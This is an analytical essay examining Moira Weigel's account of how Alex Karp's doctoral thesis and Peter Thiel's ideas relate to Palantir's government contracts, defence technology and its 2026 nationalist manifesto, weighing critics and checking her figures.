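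Weigel also overstates Karp's view a little when she writes that he makes aggressive violence "the substance of the social". In the thesis, Karp separates thinkers such as Durkheim, Marx and Parsons, who explain social order by the norms people absorb, from thinkers such as Hobbes and Nietzsche, who base it on selfishness. He places Adorno partly with Hobbes. He grants that theories based on coercion at least find room for aggression, but he builds on Parsons and warns that abandoning Parsons's framework would reduce complex societies to crude clichés. He seems to have thought that aggression was one of several things that bind a society, and that sociologists had weakened the concept.

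Karp also didn't rely on drives alone. He faulted Adorno for neglecting the particular culture in which jargon took hold, and he drew on Helmuth Plessner's *The Belated Nation*, a study of the conditions in Germany that favoured its descent into barbarism. Weigel doesn't discuss Plessner, whose part in the thesis makes it harder to accept that Karp separated jargon from history.

### Hate-reading

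In 2023 Weigel turned from Karp, who had used critical theory, to people who make a living by denouncing it. Her opening example of hate-reading, or interpreting a text in order to define oneself against it, is Mark Levin, a Fox News host whose book *American Marxism* sold 700,000 copies in three weeks in 2021. On television Levin kept calling the Frankfurt School the "Franklin School". Academics and journalists mocked him online, and he told his listeners that the mockery was "a pat on the back". Weigel points out that most of the people laughing at Levin hadn't read him either, and that they gave his book free publicity.

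In Weigel's news database, the phrase "critical race theory" never appeared in more than four American stories on any one day until September 2020. At the start of that month, the activist Christopher Rufo denounced it on Tucker Carlson's Fox News show, and three weeks later Trump banned diversity training in federal agencies. Monthly coverage rose from 146 stories in January 2021 to 2,856 in June, and there were nearly 25,000 stories in the three years to January 2023.

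Weigel analysed ten conservative guides to critical race theory. She hypothesised that they would build on the older story of cultural Marxism, give very similar accounts of it, and quote few texts. The first two hypotheses were right. All ten books linked critical race theory to cultural Marxism, although *Cynical Theories*, by Helen Pluckrose and James Lindsay, is mostly about French philosophy and deals with critical theory only in passing. The third hypothesis was wrong. Several of the books had hundreds of footnotes, and Weigel began listing the thinkers each author cited but gave up because there were too many.

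That failure is the most interesting result in the article, because it shows that ignorance can't explain the hostility. These authors had looked at the texts, though Weigel suspects that some used a search function to do it. But what they found made no difference to their conclusions. If a writer admitted to being a Marxist, they took that as proof of their case, and if not, they assumed the writer was hiding it. They described theory as a single living thing, a "virus" or something that Marxists had "spawned". Because the word "theory" meant so little to their readers, they could attach it to whatever worried a particular audience, such as schools, churches or corporate diversity programmes. Weigel thinks this helped people with different interests form a coalition. She also admits that someone could call her own method hate-reading.

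Weigel's 2025 Princeton lecture extended the idea to technology executives. In the abstract, she says that all her cases are versions of hate-reading but differ in emotional structure and purpose, and that feelings against theory can build alliances "up the network". Harvard University also lists Weigel and A. Gitomer's 2024 case study of "hate-sharing" on the social network Gab.

The term "hate-reading" suits Thiel, who made his name as an author by attacking multiculturalism in *The Diversity Myth*, but it's hard to see how it could cover Karp's thesis. Karp criticised Adorno to improve on him, and nothing in the thesis suggests that he wanted to define himself against the Frankfurt School. If Weigel now counts him as a hate-reader, she must mean the later Karp, who says that academia was "worthless" and that he was better at building things, because otherwise the term would cover almost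 any critical reading.

### Critics of Weigel's reading

In *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities*, published in July 2026, the literary scholar Jens Martin Gurr calls Weigel's essay arguably the most interesting attempt to connect Karp's thesis with Palantir, but also "simultaneously too complex and too simple". He finds it too complex because she suggests that Karp's search for hidden patterns in language foreshadowed Palantir's software, and too simple because she overlooks Hegel. In Hegel's philosophy, a contradiction can end in *Aufhebung*, which means cancelling something, preserving it and raising it to a higher level all at once. Gurr thinks Karp took this habit of thought from Frankfurt to Palantir.

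His best evidence comes from Karp's interviews. Asked in 2009 how Palantir could use so much data and still protect civil liberties, Karp answered, "Remove the contradiction and move forward." In 2018 he said that he and Thiel both owed a great deal to *Aufhebung*, and in a 2022 company video he described dissolving the contradiction between data protection and the fight against terrorism as working "in a Hegelian way". Karp has therefore named *Aufhebung*, rather than violence, as an idea he shares with Thiel.

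Gurr's evidence from the thesis is weaker. He finds Hegel or *Aufhebung* on seven of its pages and no work by Hegel in the bibliography. On some of those pages, Karp merely says that something is *aufgehoben*, which is also an everyday German word. Karp says in his introduction that his definition of aggression does not resolve the contradiction between Parsons and Adorno but develops on the basis of it, which is very different from removing the contradiction and moving forward. Gurr also says that his case hardly depends on whether Karp believes what he says about Hegel. If Karp doesn't believe it, it is a sales pitch, and there is no need to go back to the 2002 thesis to explain it.

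Steinberger, Karp's biographer, is blunter and calls Weigel's reading "strained and implausible". Vincent replies that Steinberger has missed the point, and that Weigel doesn't need the thesis to resemble data analysis because it shows that Karp's thinking is "analytical but ahistorical". This is easier to defend than Weigel's own claim that Karp had "articulated an ideology" of identification shortly before Palantir began to build tools for it. But it also proves less, since sociology departments expect their students to turn a philosopher's insights into general categories. Karp's use of Plessner also counts against calling his thinking "ahistorical".

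The writer John Ganz takes Weigel's analysis further. In Unpopular Front's *Palantir's Peculiar Sales Pitch*, he notes that Karp once studied how aggressive rhetoric binds a community, and then wrote a cliché-ridden book calling on Americans to rearm. Ganz wonders whether Karp is now using jargon on purpose and answers "Maybe," but he doesn't find the rhetoric stirring. He is right to hesitate, because bad business books are common and their authors usually aren't applying Adorno's ideas.

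None of these writers can show that Karp's thesis influenced Palantir's conduct. Palantir's founders already had a model for their software in PayPal's fraud-detection system, and they would have had it even if Karp had never gone to Frankfurt. To show that the thesis mattered, someone would have to find Karp using its ideas in a decision about a product or a customer, preferably one that an ordinary executive would have made differently.

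### Do the ideas matter at all?

Weigel later gave a reason to doubt this kind of inquiry. In her 2021 review of Chafkin's biography, she argued that people who dwell on Thiel's philosophy miss what makes him powerful, which is his network. Her 2020 essay is partly consistent with that view, because it is also about a network, and she read the thesis to find out what holds two of its members together. The review likewise says that ideas can act as "social glue". But the 2020 essay also refers to "core beliefs that animate their partnership", which is in tension with the review because it suggests that ideas motivate the partnership as well as hold it together.

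Thiel and Karp may not have needed a shared doctrine to work together. They were lonely law students who enjoyed arguing, and they could have become friends and then business partners while disagreeing about most things. Karp says of their time at law school, "We argued like feral animals," and Thiel remembers that "he was more the socialist, I was more the capitalist". Vincent adds that Thiel wanted Karp at Palantir partly for his ability to sell the company's view of a dangerous world.

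A May 2026 essay in Liberties argues for taking Thiel's philosophy seriously, calling the ideologies of men like him self-serving but "not entirely in bad faith". It relies mainly on "The Straussian Moment", which Thiel wrote for a 2004 Stanford conference, a year after he co-founded Palantir. Thiel argues there that Enlightenment thinkers gave up asking about human nature because the question had caused so much bloodshed in Europe. People in the West came to assume that everyone acts out of rational self-interest, he says, so they could not understand Osama bin Laden, a rich man with nothing material to gain from attacking America. Thiel then turns to Carl Schmitt, a Nazi legal theorist who held that politics consists of telling friends from enemies. If Schmitt is right, Thiel writes, the West "must lose the war or lose its identity". He finds a way out in the work of the philosopher Leo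 Strauss, who thought that a decent society will do whatever it must to survive but should conceal what it does.

This essay is much better evidence than Karp's thesis that Thiel and Karp share a belief about violence. Thiel wrote it as an adult, when he had a security company, and it discusses the attacks that gave the company its purpose. It supports Weigel's 2020 conclusion more than her 2021 advice.

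Thiel's writing is still poor evidence of what motivates him. In 2009 he wrote that technology was in a "deadly race" with politics and that the aim should be to get beyond politics, but seven years later he spoke at a party convention. He also recommends concealment, which makes his writing harder to rely on. The critic Paul Leslie believes that Thiel hid his real message, a prediction of Caesarism, in a passage of Oswald Spengler that he left in German. Liberties found that Thiel did translate the passage in a footnote but cut the words about Caesarism. It also warns, however, that anyone who reads this way can make a text mean almost anything. Thiel's donations and investments are easier to interpret, and Weigel recommended looking at them in 2021.

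## How does Weigel connect nationalist ideas to defence technology and AI?

Weigel connects nationalist ideas to defence technology and AI through Palantir's contracts. In her 2020 essay she argued that Thiel's support for Trump was more than a matter of personality, because it "aligns with Palantir's business interests". Political support for stronger armies, police forces and immigration agencies is good for Palantir's sales. This claim is weaker than saying that Thiel took up nationalism for the money, but safer, because it holds whether his nationalism or his business interests came first.

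### How Palantir got into the Army

Palantir needed a customer for its idea of hunting terrorists with something like PayPal's fraud software. According to *The War Against Immigrants* (2019), a report by the Latino campaign group Mijente, Palantir could never have won federal business without start-up money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. Palantir's first product, Gotham, let intelligence analysts search informants' reports, intercepted signals and other records together. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had been mapping insurgent networks by hand, according to Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), which it filed before listing its shares.

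Palantir then found supporters in the military. Weigel recounts in The New Republic that its engineers pitched the software in 2010 to Michael Flynn, who urgently asked the Defense Department for enough licences to cover the entire force in Afghanistan. H. R. McMaster also championed it. Flynn made his request under Barack Obama, and Trump later made both men national security adviser.

In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for shutting it out of the bidding for a large software database. A 1994 law requires the Army to consider cheaper commercial products instead of accepting what the big defence contractors charge. Palantir had first complained to the Government Accountability Office, which handles disputes over federal contracts, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. The courts sided with Palantir. The Army let it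 build a prototype and show it to a panel of soldiers, and in 2019 gave it a contract worth up to $800 million. SecurityWeek reported that Palantir earned $135 million from the Army between a favourable ruling in September 2018 and August 2020.

Nationalism plays very little part in this story. Palantir sued while Obama was president, relying on a procurement law from the Clinton years. Mijente thinks politics mattered anyway, because Thiel's associates took jobs in the Trump administration. Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* (2019) lists several of them. Trae Stephens, an early Palantir executive, worked on the Defense Department transition, and a Palantir lobbyist became an assistant to the defence secretary and then returned to Palantir. Axios adds that Mijente doesn't suggest Palantir broke any laws. The appointments show that the company had access, but not that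 access won it the contract.

### Patriotism as a sales pitch

Karp and Thiel defended this work by appealing to nation and civilisation. At Davos in January 2019, Karp called Silicon Valley companies that refuse to work with the US government "borderline craven". That July, at the National Conservatism Conference, Thiel called Google "seemingly treasonous" for doing business with China. He suggested that Chinese agents had infiltrated the company and asked for a government investigation. He soon made the same case in The New York Times.

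Google was easy to attack because it had given up Project Maven, a military AI programme for drones, after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir and Anduril, which Stephens founded with Palmer Luckey, each took over part of the work. Mijente points out that the employees who protested against Maven also objected to Google's plans in China, so they were not taking China's side.

Weigel observes that Karp and Thiel emphasised patriotism more when journalists, protesters and their own staff were criticising Palantir. Mijente is more cynical and says Thiel wanted Palantir to look like the only company in Silicon Valley patriotic enough for a lucrative, stable line of business. Palantir's registration statement fits both readings. In it Karp writes, "We have chosen sides," although businesses supplied more than half of the company's revenue in 2019. Fortune (2020) found a likely reason in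 Palantir's own estimates, which put the government market at $63 billion and the commercial market at $56 billion. Karp may well believe what he wrote, but he also had a commercial reason to tell investors.

### Does the money follow the politics?

Weigel cites Mijente's claim that Palantir's contracts with the US government had grown by over a billion dollars per year since Trump took office in 2017. This is impossible as a statement about income, because Palantir's total worldwide revenue was $595.4 million in 2018 and $742.6 million in 2019. Governments, including foreign ones, paid $345.5 million of the 2019 total, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir's public filing reveals plenty about its federal ambitions* (2020). That was about $90 million, or 35 percent, more than the year before.

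Mijente put the combined value of at least 29 contracts active in July 2019 at $1.5 billion. A total like this counts each contract's full value, though the government pays over several years and may never reach the maximum. The Army deal alone could account for more than half of it. Weigel may have mistaken a total for a yearly rate. She was right that the business was growing, but she overstated the growth by a factor of about ten.

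Palantir also grew under Democrats. Its work for ICE goes back to 2011, and in 2014 the Obama administration gave it $41 million to build a system for tracking immigrants' personal and criminal records. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025) reports that the work continued under Trump and Biden, and that a five-year renewal in 2022 was worth around $90 million. In November 2024, while Biden was still in office, Palantir won a Navy contract worth nearly $1 billion, according to MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025). Before the 2020 election, one observer told Fortune (2020) that the result wouldn't matter to the company, and he seems to have been right.

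Palantir's growth did speed up when Trump returned to office. An unsigned online profile, Ithildin's *Palantir Technologies*, puts revenue at $2.9 billion in 2024 and $4.475 billion in 2025. On those figures, revenue grew by about 31 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, mostly with Biden in office, and by 54 percent in 2025. But the totals include sales to businesses, which were buying a lot of AI software by then, and deportation work is a small part of the revenue. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Data intelligence group scores windfall from ICE crackdown* reports that ICE paid Palantir $88 million from January 2025 to early 2026. That is about 2 percent of a year's revenue.

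Trump's return more clearly changed what Palantir was willing to do. The company used to say it would not let the government use its tools to track immigrants broadly across the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found that this limit no longer holds, because ICE now uses Palantir's ImmigrationOS to track undocumented immigrants and deport them faster. This change supports Weigel's argument better than the billion dollars a year does.

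### Data analysis as jargon

At the end of the 2020 essay, Weigel suggests that data analysis can work like Adorno's jargon, by making the results of history look like permanent facts about people. A historian who finds a pattern asks where it came from, but a machine-learning system can use correlations in old records to sort new cases even if no one knows why the correlations exist.

Her example is a lender whose data include postcodes and mortgage defaults. If 120 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted in one postcode and 30 of 1,000 in another, the model rates the first as four times as risky. A factory may have closed there, or banks may have spent decades charging its Black families more, but the data don't include these causes. If two people with the same income and savings apply for a loan, one from each postcode, the bank turns down the applicant from the first and doesn't have to tell her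 that her address was the reason.

The bank now treats what happened to her neighbours as a fact about her. If it refuses enough people like her, houses in the area get harder to sell and more owners in trouble default because they can't sell, so the prediction helps to make itself true. As a remedy, Weigel proposes reading the figures historically and recognising that they "need not come true".

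The argument works well against a bank that never asks why people defaulted. It is less convincing as a description of data analysis in general, because statisticians look for causes, and an auditor can test a model on thousands of invented applicants, which nobody can do with a loan officer's hunch. The comparison also covers only half of Adorno's idea, because jargon consoled the people who used it and a credit score does not console a rejected borrower.

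The mortgage example isn't about Palantir either. Much of Gotham's function is to connect records that a customer already holds, which needn't involve prediction. Mijente's report describes a closer case, in which ICE uses Palantir's case-management system to classify people as gang members. ICE counted 32,200 arrests of "gang members and associates" in one long-running operation, of which 13,370 were for administrative violations. A person can be given this label without having committed a gang crime. But the operation began in 2005, years before ICE had the system, so officials were already applying such labels without Palantir's help.

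Clearview AI, which Thiel invested in in 2017, is a purer case of fixing an identity. It copied profile photos from Facebook and relied on Facebook's rule that people use their real names, so that police could put a name to a face. Thiel was backing a company that took data from Facebook, his most famous investment. His firm Founders Fund declined to invest in Clearview. ICE signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Weigel discusses the company in her 2021 review but doesn't call its product jargon. Unlike a face match, which is already right or wrong when it is made, a risk score is a guess about a future that the bank can help to bring about.

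These texts concern surveillance and classification. Weigel doesn't discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe or AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Her research now extends to new developments in AI and machine translation, but her main argument about machine learning and the tech right is still in the closing pages of the 2020 essay, which she wrote before ChatGPT existed.

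### The manifesto

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, made the nationalism explicit. Gurr calls the book's position "techno-nationalism" and lists the superiority of Western civilisation and militarised borders among its themes. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X. The post drew 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

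The first point is that American technology companies have a "moral debt" to the United States, because they couldn't have succeeded without it. Other points are that AI weapons will replace nuclear ones as the main deterrent, that the United States should consider bringing back the draft, and that some cultures are "regressive and harmful". Karp had made part of this case in 2020, when he wrote in the registration statement that companies exist only because the state grants them the privilege.

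A company that sells military AI gains from the claim that AI weapons are inevitable, but the manifesto's points about the draft and better pay for public servants seem less likely to sell software. Some points could lose Palantir customers. Several German police forces use its software, and the manifesto says that the "postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone". DW quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, urging Europe to drop the company, and reports that North Rhine-Westphalia had already called for new bids, with its police contract due to expire in October. If Karp was willing to annoy European governments, he probably means at least some of this, and Weigel's account of how ideas and interests align can't explain those points.

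The sociologist Roger Burrows goes further than Weigel. In the abstract of a lecture at the Australian National University, he argues that the philosophy behind the manifesto cannot be separated from the software. This is hard to reconcile with Greece and the Netherlands using Palantir's Foundry to track Covid, since both bought a data platform without having to accept the manifesto's views on conscription.

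Investors have put large sums into defence tech, meaning venture-backed companies that sell software, drones and other systems to armed forces and security agencies. Anduril was valued at $14 billion in August 2024 and at $30.5 billion in June 2025, when Founders Fund invested $1 billion. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Anduril and Palantir agreed in December 2024 to train AI on military data together, and also mentions reported talks about joint bids with SpaceX and OpenAI. The state invests too. Akram-Boshar (2026) describes a billion-dollar research incubator through which the Department of Homeland Security helps to create the surveillance tools it buys. Thiel's network is part of this boom, but OpenAI's interest suggests that a company can seek military work without sharing his politics.

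### A divided right

The American right disagrees about AI, so nationalism and the technology business don't fit together neatly. In 2025 Thiel gave a series of lectures arguing that the Antichrist could take power by promising to protect people from catastrophes, including runaway AI. On this view, anyone who wants a world body to restrain AI would be helping the Antichrist take power. Thiel isn't against all state action, since he asked the government to investigate Google in 2019. He fears a world government, as nationalists do, and that fear also suits his interests as an investor in AI.

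Thiel helped fund Josh Hawley's career, but at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Hawley warned that AI threatened American workers. Thiel had attacked Google at the same conference six years earlier. The group Humans First now says it speaks for Trump's base on AI, though *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who say the group has no influence in the White House. Axios also reports that progressives in Congress hope to work with libertarian Republicans against surveillance, which is Palantir's business.

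Other technologists want to leave the nation behind. The investor Balaji Srinivasan argues in *The Network State* (2022) that online communities should buy land around the world and seek diplomatic recognition. Someone who wants to exit the United States has little reason to support Karp's draft. Thiel has backed both sides. He co-founded Palantir and a few years later funded the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to start new societies at sea. Weigel's network can include both nationalists and people who want to leave the nation behind, because she says that Thiel connects them, not that they share a programme.

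### Karp the progressive

After Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Karp told Politico that he had been a Democrat his whole life. He used the word "progressive" eight times, according to *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords* (Tangermann, 2026), and applied it to all of Palantir's products. Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator whom Palantir had just hired as an adviser, sat beside him.

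Few commentators believed Karp's claim that Palantir is progressive. Zhang (2026), in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*, noted that Karp gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising group, in 2024. Bellack (2026), in *Alex Karp’s post-election damage control*, collected two years of Karp's remarks, including his praise of Trump as "brilliant", and concluded that he wanted to protect his contracts from the new Congress. Ecarma (2026), in *Palantir rebrands as “progressive”*, recalled Karp's prediction that AI would empower working-class, often male voters at the expense of the educated women who vote Democratic.

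The label wasn't new, though. Karp called himself a progressive when he first met his biographer in 2019, according to Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025), and Gurr noted in July 2026, months before the election, that he still did. Karp said that "being unpopular pays the bills," and told the biographer he had turned to Trump because Democrats wouldn't act on immigration or Iran and wouldn't talk about antisemitism.

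On balance the interview supports Weigel. She claimed that the ideas fit the business, and Karp is behaving as she would expect by courting whichever party controls the budget. She also never tied his nationalism to the Republicans. When she wrote about him, he was promising to vote for any Democrat against Trump, and she was struck by how easily he combined left-wing language with Palantir's work. The interview would have counted against her if Karp had disowned the manifesto or given up military contracts to please his new friends. However, the interview does weaken the idea that he and Thiel belong to one political camp.

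### Palantir's defence, and the word "fascist"

Palantir has a better defence than that interview. In the 2020 registration statement, Karp argues that a small group of engineers in California shouldn't decide how a government uses technology. They know how to build software, he writes, but they "do not know more about how society should be organized". He adds that a country that sends soldiers into danger owes them tools that work. The company also says that it doesn't collect or sell data, and that its software lets customers control who sees what.

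The argument about engineers is a good one, because voters can remove a president but not Google's staff. But it's awkward for Palantir, which later published 22 opinions on how society should be organised. Leaving the decision to the government also doesn't free the supplier of all responsibility. According to Mijente, ICE used Palantir's case-management system in 2017 to find and arrest 443 relatives of children who had crossed the border alone. Palantir could have declined to support that work.

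Several critics call this politics fascist. Mudde called the manifesto "Technofascism pure!" Duran, in *Palantir Wants To Be The Government*, concedes that people often use the word loosely but says it fits here in its specific sense. The manifesto does rank cultures, glorify military strength and dismiss pluralism as "hollow". Karp has argued that Trump is not a fascist.

There are good reasons not to call Palantir's 22 points fascist. Fascist movements mobilised crowds behind a leader and destroyed elections, and the points don't propose either. One of them warns people against looking to politics to nourish their souls, which is close to the opposite of what fascists offered. The call for a draft echoes Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman who thought everyone should share the risk of war. A company can help an authoritarian government a great deal without having a fascist philosophy,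 and Palantir's contracts are better evidence of that help than labels such as "fascist".

In May 2026 a British philosophy journal advertised an online discussion of the manifesto with Weigel as a speaker. The organisers, not Weigel, asked whether the manifesto was "a version of technofascism". In the 2020 essay she wrote of "nationalist projects", a description that needs less proof than "technofascism".
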